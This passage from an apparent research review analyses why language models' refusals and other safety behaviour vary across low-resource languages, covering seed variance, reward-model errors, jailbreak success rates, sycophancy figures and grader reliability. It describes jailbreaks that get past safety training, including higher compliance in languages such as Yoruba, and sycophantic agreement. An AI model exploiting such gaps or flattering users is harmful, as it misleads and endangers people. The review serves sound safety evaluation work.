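Some of the variation between runs may also have come from when each run stopped. English accuracy levelled off during training, but accuracy in Spanish and Japanese kept swinging by several points. When Japanese accuracy on news topics changed between two saved versions, English accuracy changed in the same direction only 42% of the time. Keung and colleagues suspect "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses some of its multilingual knowledge as it trains on English. Forgetting lowers the centre, but if each run stops at a different point in the decline, the results look like random spread.

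Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, looked for the cause. They used two encoders and four tasks: inference, finding names, labelling parts of speech and parsing sentences. English and Arabic served as source languages, with eight target languages in all. For each pair of languages, they trained one model on the source language alone and another on both languages, starting from the same weights. They then mixed the two sets of weights:

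θ(α) = α θ_both + (1 − α) θ_source.

Setting α = 0 gives the model trained on one language, α = 1 gives the bilingual model, and values in between give models on the line connecting them. Accuracy in the source language stayed about the same along the line, but accuracy in the target language rose smoothly as α increased. The source-language data therefore does not steer training towards the end of the line that works better in the target language.

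Wu and colleagues also found that small changes to the weights of a model trained on one language considerably alter its accuracy in the target language, but have little effect in the source language. They argue that this explains why results vary so much between seeds in the target language and so little in the source language. The effect was weaker for XLM-R, the larger of the two encoders, which suggests that better pretraining reduces the problem. A few examples in the target language might also steer training towards weights that work better in that language.

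The mixing test is good evidence that models with equal English accuracy can differ in Hindi. It is weaker evidence that accidents of training cause such differences, because Wu and colleagues used target-language data to find the better end of the line, and different random seeds might not make models vary in that direction. The target languages were also all widely written, such as German, Hindi and Chinese.

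### Repeating the post-training of chat models

A much larger experiment on refusals suggests that chance differences in post-training matter less than chance differences in pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 pretraining datasets and, for each dataset, three one-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds. They put each model through the same fine-tuning and preference training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The resulting 150 chat models each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past safety training, 20 times per prompt.

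Chang and colleagues correlated the rates at which each prompt got past refusal in pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only twenty answers. The correlation averaged 0.984 for two chat models built on the same pretrained model, 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models with different pretraining data. Repeating a pretraining run with its original seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because computation on graphics chips is not perfectly reproducible.

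So changing the order of the post-training data barely affected which prompts got past the models, but it had more effect on how many did. The post-training seed accounted for about 19% of the variance between models in their overall rate of non-refusal, the pretraining run for 32% and the pretraining data for 49%, although these shares are imprecise. Individual prompts could still change status. Of the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten, 75% got past its twin with the other post-training seed equally reliably.

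Applying these results to Hausa is partly guesswork. The safety data included jailbreaks, so these prompts were not thinly covered. In a language missing from the post-training data, the order of the examples might matter more, because no examples correct the model's behaviour there, or less, because none act on it directly. Chang and colleagues compare seeds, datasets and model sizes, not languages, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* used only English prompts. Neither experiment can therefore show whether further post-training changes a chat model's behaviour more in Hausa than in English. Models far larger than a billion parameters could also behave differently.

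### How thin data moves the centre and the spread together

To calculate how much variation to expect, let one number stand for a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests in Swahili. It is 0 in the pretrained model, and the developer wants it to be 1. Before any post-training, the plausible values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each Swahili example gives the target value plus noise with variance 1.

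Suppose there are n examples and their readings happen to average exactly 1. By Bayes' rule, the plausible values then have

mean = n/(n + 1) and variance = 1/(n + 1).

The starting belief counts as one extra example with a value of 0. A thousand real examples overwhelm it, but five do not.

English can help if the two languages share features. Let ρ be the correlation between the English and Swahili tendencies before training, and suppose there is so much English data that the English value is certain to be 1. Without any Swahili examples, the Swahili value then has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². With n Swahili examples,

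mean = [n + ρ/(1 − ρ²)] / [n + 1/(1 − ρ²)] and variance = 1 / [n + 1/(1 − ρ²)].

The table assumes that each training run picks one plausible value at random, and that a model refuses if its value is above 0.5.

| Swahili examples | Correlation with English | Centre | Variance between copies | Copies that comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | almost none |
| 5 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 21% |
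| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.097 | 8% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 18% |

Thin data both moves the centre away from the target and widens the spread, so on this account a test that found only one of these effects would be surprising. With five examples and no help from English, the variance is 0.167, six times the squared bias of 0.028. A feature shared with English reduces both. If the correlation is 0.9, a language with no examples has a centre closer to the target than five examples alone would give it, but a slightly larger variance.

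The spread widens because we assumed that training picks a plausible value at random. If training returned the average of the plausible values instead, all copies trained on the same examples would be identical. Copies that each had their own fresh set of n examples could still differ, with a variance between copies of n/(n + 1)². That is 0.139 for five examples, peaks at 0.25 for one, and is zero for none. With no Swahili data, all the copies would stay at the pretrained model's value, so there would be no spread where the data was thinnest.

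Real training lies between these two versions. Copies that share a pretrained model start from the same weights, and the correlation of 0.984 that Chang and colleagues found suggests they stay close. Separate pretraining runs behave more like random picks.

### One trained model is a fixed function

Suppose the random version is right and 21% of copies comply with a harmful request in Swahili. The developer still deploys only one copy. That copy refuses every time if its value is above 0.5 and complies every time if it is below, so no user sees any inconsistency. The developer could not have predicted the outcome from the training recipe, but could discover it with a single test of the finished model.

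Differences between retrained copies of a model can also appear as differences between wordings within one copy, if each wording of a request depends on a different accident of training. Suppose that, across retrained copies, the value for any one wording has variance v, and the values for two wordings have correlation c. The variance between wordings within a single copy is then v(1 − c) on average, and the variance between the copies' averages is vc. With five examples, v is 0.167, so the variance between wordings within one copy is 0.017 if c is 0.9 and 0.150 if c is 0.1. In the second case, users of a single copy would see almost all of the variation from retraining as inconsistency between wordings.

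Stability then depends on whether the model treats two Swahili wordings as the same request. If it understands Swahili well, it will probably use the same features for both, so c will be high and its behaviour will be steady, even if wrong. If it understands Swahili poorly, it may react to particular words. The shortage of pretraining text might therefore cause more spread across rewordings than the shortage of post-training examples.

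Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, by contrast, depends on the probabilities the finished model assigns. Thin data can increase this variation just by moving the refusal rate closer to one half, but the underlying fault is then that the model's behaviour is centred in the wrong place.

Users encounter the differences between training runs when a developer replaces one model with another. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the attack that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs of models with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. A developer who fixes one model's known weaknesses in Hausa may find different ones in its successor.

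### The reward model as a second source of spread

RLHF can add variation of its own, because the reward model is also a product of training. This applies only if the developer includes prompts in the language concerned. For a simple choice between refusing and complying, the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

log-odds of refusing = log-odds before RLHF + (r_refuse − r_comply)/β.

The penalty β is often small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the scores. Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses half the time, β is 0.1 and the correct difference in scores is 0.3. With correct scores, the model refuses 95% of the time after RLHF. If the reward model understates the difference by 0.2, it refuses 73% of the time, and if the reward model overstates it by 0.2, it refuses 99% of the time. Both errors move the centre, and the first also makes the model's answers to the same prompt visibly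 inconsistent.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar performance on familiar data can give very different rewards during alignment, when the answers they score are no longer like those they trained on. Combining several reward models helped, especially when they differed in pretraining seed and not only in fine-tuning seed. But some faults remained because every model in the group made similar errors, which averaging can't cancel. Unfamiliar answers evidently produce both errors that differ between models and errors that the models share.

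*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper based on a review of 207 studies. It puts the accuracy of reward models in low-resource languages at 49–50%, which is no better than chance, regardless of model scale. It argues that such reward models give RLHF no useful training signal.

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their figure comes mainly from one experiment, reported in *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), and needs replication. Shen, Tan and colleagues machine-translated an English preference dataset into several languages and trained one reward model on all of them. It picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones (here Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). A modified version of the training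 gave 65.9% and 49.9%. Results from one reward model cannot support a claim about every scale.

The experiment is also poor evidence about thin post-training data, because Shen and colleagues balanced their data across languages. The reward model had plenty of examples in Hausa and still didn't learn from them. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of pretraining text, but poor translation may also have contributed. If a translation system garbles two answers in Kamba badly enough, nothing in the text shows which was better.

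Lucas and colleagues also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which reports much better results. It tested 25 reward models on translated comparisons in 23 languages, and average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. The test did not include Hausa or Kamba, so reward models might still be close to chance in those languages, but the figure of 49–50% doesn't apply to every language with less data than English.

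The drop in accuracy from English to other languages depended heavily on the type of reward model. It was about 3 points for general language models asked to act as judges, and more than 8 points for dedicated reward models and models trained with DPO. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language listed, whereas Tülu 2 13B, an open model trained with DPO, ranged from 57.5% in Persian to 73.6% in German. Gureja and colleagues report such differences as variance across languages, but they are gaps in accuracy between one language and another.

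Gureja and colleagues also checked whether each reward model preferred the same answer after translation. None always did, and higher accuracy did not guarantee greater consistency. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate across languages than Llama 3 70B (76.6% against 71.8%), but its judgments in other languages matched its English ones less closely.

Neither study measures whether reward models trained with different seeds disagree more in low-resource languages. Measuring this would help explain an accuracy of 50%, which can arise in two ways. A reward model might choose more or less at random. A second model trained with another seed would then agree with it only about half the time, and RLHF would produce different chat models from the two. Or the reward model might follow an irrelevant rule, such as preferring the longer answer, that happens to be right half the time. Models trained with different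 seeds would then agree almost perfectly, and all the resulting chat models would be wrong in the same way.

The chat models that Shen and colleagues trained don't settle the question. RLHF raised their rate of harmful answers from 70.6% to 78.0% in low-resource languages, but also from 57.4% to 66.0% in high-resource languages, where the reward model was better than chance. Near-random scoring therefore can't be the only cause of the increases.

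### What else thin data could do

Thin data might leave a model with its pretrained behaviour rather than make it erratic. If post-training included no examples from a language or culture, and the model shared no features between it and those that were included, post-training would not change the model's behaviour there. Copies built on the same pretrained model would then agree.

Shen and colleagues found a partial version of this in Llama 2. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers at similar rates in high-resource and low-resource languages, 77.4% and 80.4%. In Meta's chat version, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so training lowered the rate by about 42 points in high-resource languages and 23 in low-resource ones. These rates exclude irrelevant replies, which made up 63% of the chat model's replies in low-resource languages, so the 57.0% applies only to the other 37%. Falling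 back on pretrained behaviour could also make a model look erratic, because a pretrained model may continue the same prompt in different ways. Answers could then vary more across repeated samples even if retrained copies of the model behaved alike.

A model might also apply an English rule confidently where it doesn't belong. Suppose a question concerns a local custom on which the two cultures differ, so the right value in Swahili is 0, but the correlation with English is still 0.9. With no Swahili examples, the centre is 0.9 and the variance 0.19, the same as when the English rule was correct. Five Swahili examples that average 0 lower the centre only to 0.46, and the variance falls to 0.097, as it would if the English rule were correct. A stronger correlation would make the model steadier and its centre more wrong. Consistent answers are therefore not evidence that a model has learned the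 local norm.

Finally, thin data might do no harm. If requests for a bomb recipe activate the same features in every language, and those features control refusal equally well in each, then training the model to refuse in English also teaches it to refuse in Swahili. The even scores of GPT-4 Turbo as a judge and the gentler slope for XLM-R suggest that transfer improves as models get stronger. Transfer is most likely to work for requests that are dangerous everywhere, provided the model understands the language.

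To tell these possibilities apart, a developer could post-train several copies of one pretrained model and give each the same requests in English and Hausa, using several wordings and repeated runs. If Hausa behaviour resembled that of the pretrained model, post-training would not have affected it. If the copies agreed with one another but not with what Hausa speakers consider right, they would have learned the wrong rule. If post-training transferred cleanly, the Hausa results would match the English ones. If it left Hausa behaviour underspecified, the copies would disagree with one another. The deployed model itself would be less stable in Hausa only if a single copy's answers varied more across wordings and runs in Hausa than in English, at similar refusal rates.

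## Refusals and other safety behaviour across languages

Most multilingual safety tests run each prompt once on a finished model, so they measure cross-language gaps and not spread.

Gaps in safety behaviour between languages became well known in 2023 and 2024. Deng, Zhang and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, and tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on it. According to a summary in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), both models gave harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Shen and colleagues then found that safety training had lowered Llama 2's rate of harmful answers about twice as much in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones.

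Open models still show large gaps in refusal between languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes a test of three models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B with 74.9%. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the larger Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

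These rates also limit how much the model's behaviour can vary between repeated runs, because that variation cannot exceed the total variance. By the p(1 − p) rule, the total variance is 0.047 in English, 0.237 in Yoruba and 0.074 in Tajik. The limit is therefore only a little higher in Tajik, where safety training failed most completely, than in English.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

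Zhang and colleagues gave the MultiJail prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, many of them the developers' smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested most models at four sampling settings, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. They ran each prompt ten times in each of the resulting 61 configurations, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and they then sorted them into safe and unsafe. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations.

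A raw failure rate mixes several causes. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams, separates a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the candidate is a model, the question is a prompt, and a safe answer counts as correct. For prompt i, model j and language L,

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]),

where σ is the logistic function and

- θⱼ is the model's general safety
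- δⱼL is the adjustment to that model's safety in language L
- βᵢ is the difficulty of answering the prompt safely in English
- γL is the extra difficulty of the language, for all models and prompts
- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language
- αᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α is 2, θ is 1 and β is −0.3. The chance of a safe answer in English is then σ(2 × 1.3), or 93%. If δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the chance falls to 86%. If this prompt also has a τ of 0.5 in Swahili, it falls to 69%.

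The data alone cannot determine these values uniquely, because raising every τ in a language and lowering its γ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that keeps τ small unless the data clearly show a gap. In simulations, this choice of anchors worked well when some prompts were harder outside English and others were easier, but badly when half the prompts were harder and none were easier.

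The language terms in the statistical model describe only where answers are centred. The steepness α varies by prompt but not by language, so the statistical model cannot represent a language in which answers are noisier at the same average. That simplification may not hold. In a separate check on candidate prompts that were not chosen as anchors, the relation between a language model's overall safety and its safety on the prompt differed from the English relation in 5.6 of nine languages on average. The check does not show whether the relation was flatter in low-resource languages, and the differences may be small, since so much data makes even small ones detectable.

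English had the highest rate of unsafe answers overall, and 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, so the results do not support a simple rule that less data means less safety. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the count of 22 overstates the independent evidence, but the share was similar with one configuration per model (six of 16). On a second dataset, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, with eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok than on the first dataset. Which models are least safe in English therefore depends partly on the prompts.

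Much of a model's behaviour in a new language is also predictable from its behaviour in others. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation to all but one language, it rated a randomly chosen safe result in the omitted language as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Predictions based only on each model's overall failure rate did so 70% of the time. Prompts that produce unsafe results in one language thus tend to produce them in others, which would not happen if behaviour outside English were arbitrary.

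The prompt-specific gaps, τ, measure how far behaviour on individual prompts departs from that pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that τ was larger than the size of the language-wide effect, γ, for 44% of prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. But this threshold varies between languages because γ does. The average absolute value of τ was highest in Javanese, at 0.89, but in Swahili it was 0.60, lower than in Korean (0.78) and Vietnamese (0.65). The evidence for unusually large gaps is therefore good for Javanese but weak for Swahili.

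A prompt's τ is a stable property of the prompt as written, since estimates from separate sets of runs correlate at 0.89. MultiJail has only one translation of each prompt per language, so a large τ in Javanese could reflect a cross-language gap, where the models treat the request itself differently in Javanese. It could also reflect rewording spread, where the models react to one particular Javanese phrasing and might respond differently to a second translation. Language and type of harm together explain only 8% of the variance in τ, so the gaps are mostly specific to individual prompts, as sensitivity to wording would predict. Testing two or three independent translations of each prompt would distinguish the two explanations.

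### Do answers vary more in low-resource languages?

Ten runs per prompt also allow a direct measure of resampling spread. Zhang and colleagues used entropy, which for a prompt with a probability p of a safe answer is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when every run has the same outcome and 1 when the outcomes split evenly. Javanese, Bengali and Swahili had the highest average entropy and the most prompts with mixed outcomes. English was lowest on both measures.

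Entropy, like p(1 − p), depends only on p, so a lower refusal rate alone could produce this result. But English had more unsafe answers than the other languages, so it would have had the highest entropy if failures were spread evenly over models and prompts. Its failures must instead have come largely from combinations of model and prompt that fail nearly every time, while failures in low-resource languages were more scattered. The simplest form of the objection therefore does not explain the finding.

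A finding that refusals are less stable in a language, and not only differently centred, might not hold up when each model is compared with itself across languages. Suppose a lax model refuses a certain prompt 2% of the time in English and a strict model refuses it 98% of the time. In Javanese, both move two units of log-odds towards the middle, to 13% and 87%. The average refusal rate is 50% in both languages, but the average variance within each model rises from 0.02 to 0.11, because each model's centre on that prompt has moved closer to the threshold for refusing. Zhang and colleagues reported a somewhat similar pattern, with Grok and DeepSeek generally safer outside English and GPT and Claude less safe.

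Comparing English and Javanese within each model, at equal average refusal rates, would remove this effect. Other researchers could do this with the data Zhang and colleagues have published. Until someone does, the higher entropy shows that users of low-resource languages got less consistent answers, but not why.

Across the 61 configurations, entropy rose with the model's estimated safety (correlation 0.59). A model that always refuses has no entropy, but Zhang and colleagues explain that safer models often operate close to the boundary between refusing and complying, while Grok fails more consistently. Sixteen of the 61 configurations are Grok, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between Grok and the other models, but even then low entropy is a poor sign of safety.

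The grader is another possible source of entropy. If a grader mislabels 2% of answers at random, a prompt with ten safe answers will appear to have mixed outcomes 18% of the time. When GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same answers, they disagreed on whether the answer was safe for 16.0% of the Javanese answers and 9.5% of the English ones. Some of the extra entropy in Javanese may therefore come from the grading. In Swahili, they disagreed on only 11.0%, so grading is a less likely explanation for the higher entropy there.

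### When disagreement between languages is called instability

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. The paper's "prompt-level entropy" describes how the labels are distributed over languages and models. Because each prompt ran only once per language, it cannot separate differences between languages from the variation that repeated runs in one language would have shown.

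Requiring all twelve labels to match is also a strict test. If each answer had an independent 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would match only 14% of the time. Some mismatches would presumably appear even if the model answered twelve times in English, since about a quarter of prompts in Larsen's English tests received more than one label over twenty runs.

The labels can create disagreement because GPT-4o's instructions defined "safe" to include an appropriate refusal but also had a separate "refusal" label. Two identical refusals could therefore count as a mismatch. Answers stopped at 200 tokens, and the guidelines for human annotators, which mirrored GPT-4o's, counted incomplete answers as ambiguous. Many tokenizers break Odia or Kannada into more tokens per word than English, which leaves less text within the limit. This may partly explain why so many answers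 in those languages were labelled ambiguous, up to 53.8% for Qwen 1.5 in Odia. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked for unknown tokens and found none, but they used the tokenizers of two other models.

Their measure of variation across languages is also misleading when the average is near zero. Qwen 1.5's share of safe answers had the smallest standard deviation of the ten models, at 4.0 percentage points, but only 4.6% of its answers were safe, so that share had little room to vary. Grok-3, with 84% safe answers, had a standard deviation of 7 points. Some of the gaps are still too large to attribute to the labels. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali.

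*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* covers a different safety behaviour, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is sound. It compares six open models in 38 languages, grouped as high-resource, low-resource and "zero-shot". The five zero-shot languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from standard instruction data. For each prompt, the testers supplied two fixed replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing, rather than having the models write their own. They recorded which reply each model assigned the higher average log-probability per token.

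| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The figures are the shares of cases in which the model favoured the agreeing reply. They show where the model's behaviour is centred, not how much it varies between runs, because the calculation involves no sampling and gives the same result each time.

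A model that could not tell the two replies apart would favour the agreeing one about half the time, unless something irrelevant influenced its choice. Mistral's rise from 28.0% to 57.2% could therefore mean either that it prefers to agree with speakers of Khmer or Lao, or that it has lost the preference against agreeing that it shows in better-covered languages. In the second case, a small change in wording might reverse its choice, and the problem would be closer to instability than to a different centre. The increase was almost identical for dangerous and neutral topics (28.8 and 29.0 points for Mistral), which would fit a general loss of the ability to tell the replies apart. But several models favoured agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is too often for random choice. Publishing the differences in log-probability between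 the two replies would show how firm these preferences are.

The most reassuring result comes from *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well six models identify reports of human-rights violations and of attacks on the people who defend those rights. The reports were in Russian, Ukrainian or English, and only the language of the instructions varied. Performance was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Across instruction languages, the standard deviation of F1 was between 0.011 and 0.028 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 0.055 for Llama 3 8B and 0.147 for Mistral 7B. With instructions in Lingala and Burmese, Claude scored 0.83, Gemini 0.80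 and DeepSeek 0.78.

Nemkova and colleagues conclude that alignment, rather than scale, makes models stable, but their comparison cannot establish this because the two unstable models are small and had also been instruction-tuned. The task was also easier than a conversation entirely in Lingala would have been, because the models judged text in a widely used language.

A steady F1 score can also hide changes in individual labels. When Nemkova and colleagues compared each language with English using McNemar's test, Claude's labels differed significantly in 83% of the languages and DeepSeek's in all of them. McNemar's test compares the number of labels that switched in each direction, so it detects a shift in the centre, such as a greater tendency to answer "yes". A model that flipped a fifth of its labels, equally in both directions, would show no significant difference. The four steadier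 models all gave the right label in every instruction language for 34% of the social media posts and 38% of the news reports. This standard is demanding, and it again combines differences between languages with differences between models.

### Mistranslated prompts

A poor translation can change a request enough to alter the right response. Native speakers rated 945 of the MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali for Zhang and colleagues. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so about 11% had problems. In one Bengali prompt, the translation replaced illegal drugs with medicine. A model that answers such a prompt more readily than the English version may be behaving correctly.

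These translation errors account for some of the most extreme gaps but few of the ordinary ones. Poorly translated prompts had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations, yet automatic measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ. No native speakers rated the Swahili or Javanese translations, so the conclusion for those languages depends on the automatic measures. These measures agreed only loosely with the human ratings in the three languages where Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

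A faithful translation may still fail to convey the point of the request. Of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps, native speakers thought 12 involved a concept foreign to the culture or came across differently there, for instance as less threatening. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as plausibly harmless, so a refusal is not obviously the right answer to those.

### Incomprehension that looks like safety

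Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check Grok's answers for incomprehension and found that Grok rarely misunderstood low-resource languages. They chose Grok because it was the only model family that showed signs of the problem. GPT-4.1 mini classified 4.0% of the Javanese answers as incomprehension, compared with 1.8% in Swahili and 0.6% in English. Excluding these answers changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point, so incomprehension does not explain why Grok was less safe in English. The audit counted every refusal as genuine, so it would miss cases where a model misread a request and then refused it.

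The problem is much more serious in smaller and older models. Anyanwu and colleagues wrote 400 harmful prompts in English, many about Nigerian politics and society, and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole with much English vocabulary. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of the answers. Each cell shows percentages for English / Yoruba / Pidgin.

| Model | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
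|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |

Qwen3 understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts, so its low rates of harmful answers and refusals in Yoruba are weak evidence about its alignment. GPT-4o mini's results are much better evidence that alignment is differently centred in Yoruba, because the model understood most of the prompts and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Gemini understood nearly all the prompts and was, if anything, safer in Yoruba than in English.

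The comprehension scores are also flawed. GPT-4o mini surely understood more than 50% of the English prompts, so the annotators probably counted many of its refusals as failures to understand, although they evidently did not do this for Gemini. The Yoruba scores are more reliable for the five models that hardly ever refused.

The table also gives reason to doubt the highest compliance rates reported elsewhere. In the 2025 test of 14 languages, Llama 3.1 8B was scored as complying with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues also found that the model did not refuse in Yoruba, but only 11% of its answers were harmful. The prompts differed, but a classifier that counts every non-refusal as compliance could produce the higher figure even if most of the answers were useless.

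Counting refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes experiments in Hausa in which the refusal rate reached its ceiling for every version of the model. Even the version without safety training appeared safe, because it could not write fluent Hausa.

### Judges that read some languages less well

Researchers usually have another model grade the answers, and its accuracy can differ between languages. In *IndicSafe*, agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the average kappa between GPT-5.2 and two human evaluators was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese and 1.00 in Swahili, each based on only 30 answers. Outside Chinese, Thai and Bengali, the evaluators read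 the answers through Google Translate, so translation errors could have misled them.

The choice of judge can affect measured safety more than the language does. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) applied three specialised safety classifiers to the same Arabic answers. For a model called Karnak, 19.8% of answers were unsafe according to Qwen3Guard (counting borderline answers as unsafe), 8.8% according to Llama Guard 4 and 0.8% according to PolyGuard. PolyGuard ranked Karnak as the safest of three models, while the other two classifiers ranked it last. On a sample that humans had labelled, PolyGuard detected only 6.7% of the unsafe answers.

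A general-purpose model may not judge safety much better. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) reports that seven models gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 4.6% of harmful prompts in Arabic dialects, as judged by GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 disagreed with a human on 22% of a sample of 242 answers (kappa 0.44), so small differences between the models mean little. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) adds that judges agree less about answers in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters.

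Simple word searches are even less reliable for detecting refusals. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The detector searched for English refusal phrases, so it could recognise a refusal written in Hausa only through a rule for very short answers. The study also used only 14 prompts per language, and the English prompts were blunt while the others were placed in a cultural setting. When native speakers scored the older Gemini 2.0 Flash for Anyanwu and colleagues, they found a much smaller drop in refusals from English to Yoruba, and fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English.

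A weak judge can make a stable model look erratic, and if the judge's errors in a language all go the same way, it can also make the model's average behaviour look shifted. Native speakers would need to grade repeated answers to the same prompts to rule out both effects.

### Dialects as a cleaner test

Testing models in dialects avoids some of these problems. A model that understands a standard language usually understands much of its dialects, but may have been trained on few safety examples in them. If scarce safety data were enough to weaken alignment, alignment should be weaker in a dialect even when the model understands it almost as well as the standard language.

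In Arabic, the effect is small and depends on the model. Abdelnasser and colleagues put 8,270 harmful prompts into Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties (Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan) and tested three Arabic-focused models. From Modern Standard Arabic to the dialects, averaged over dialects and types of harm, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 21.5% to 25.4% for Karnak and from 11.4% to 12.9% for Fanar. For ALLaM it fell from 7.4% to 6.6%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Karnak's shift is 0.22 in log-odds, compared with 1.85 for Qwen 2.5 14B between English and Belarusian.

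Some categories changed more than the averages. In Moroccan Arabic, ALLaM's rate of unsafe answers about intellectual property rose from 22.9% to 40.4%, while across the dialects its rate for weapons of mass destruction fell from 19.5% to 11.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the dialect versions, and native speakers checked only 120 of them, all Egyptian. The models ran at temperature zero with one answer per prompt, so the results measure average behaviour but not how much answers to the same prompt vary.

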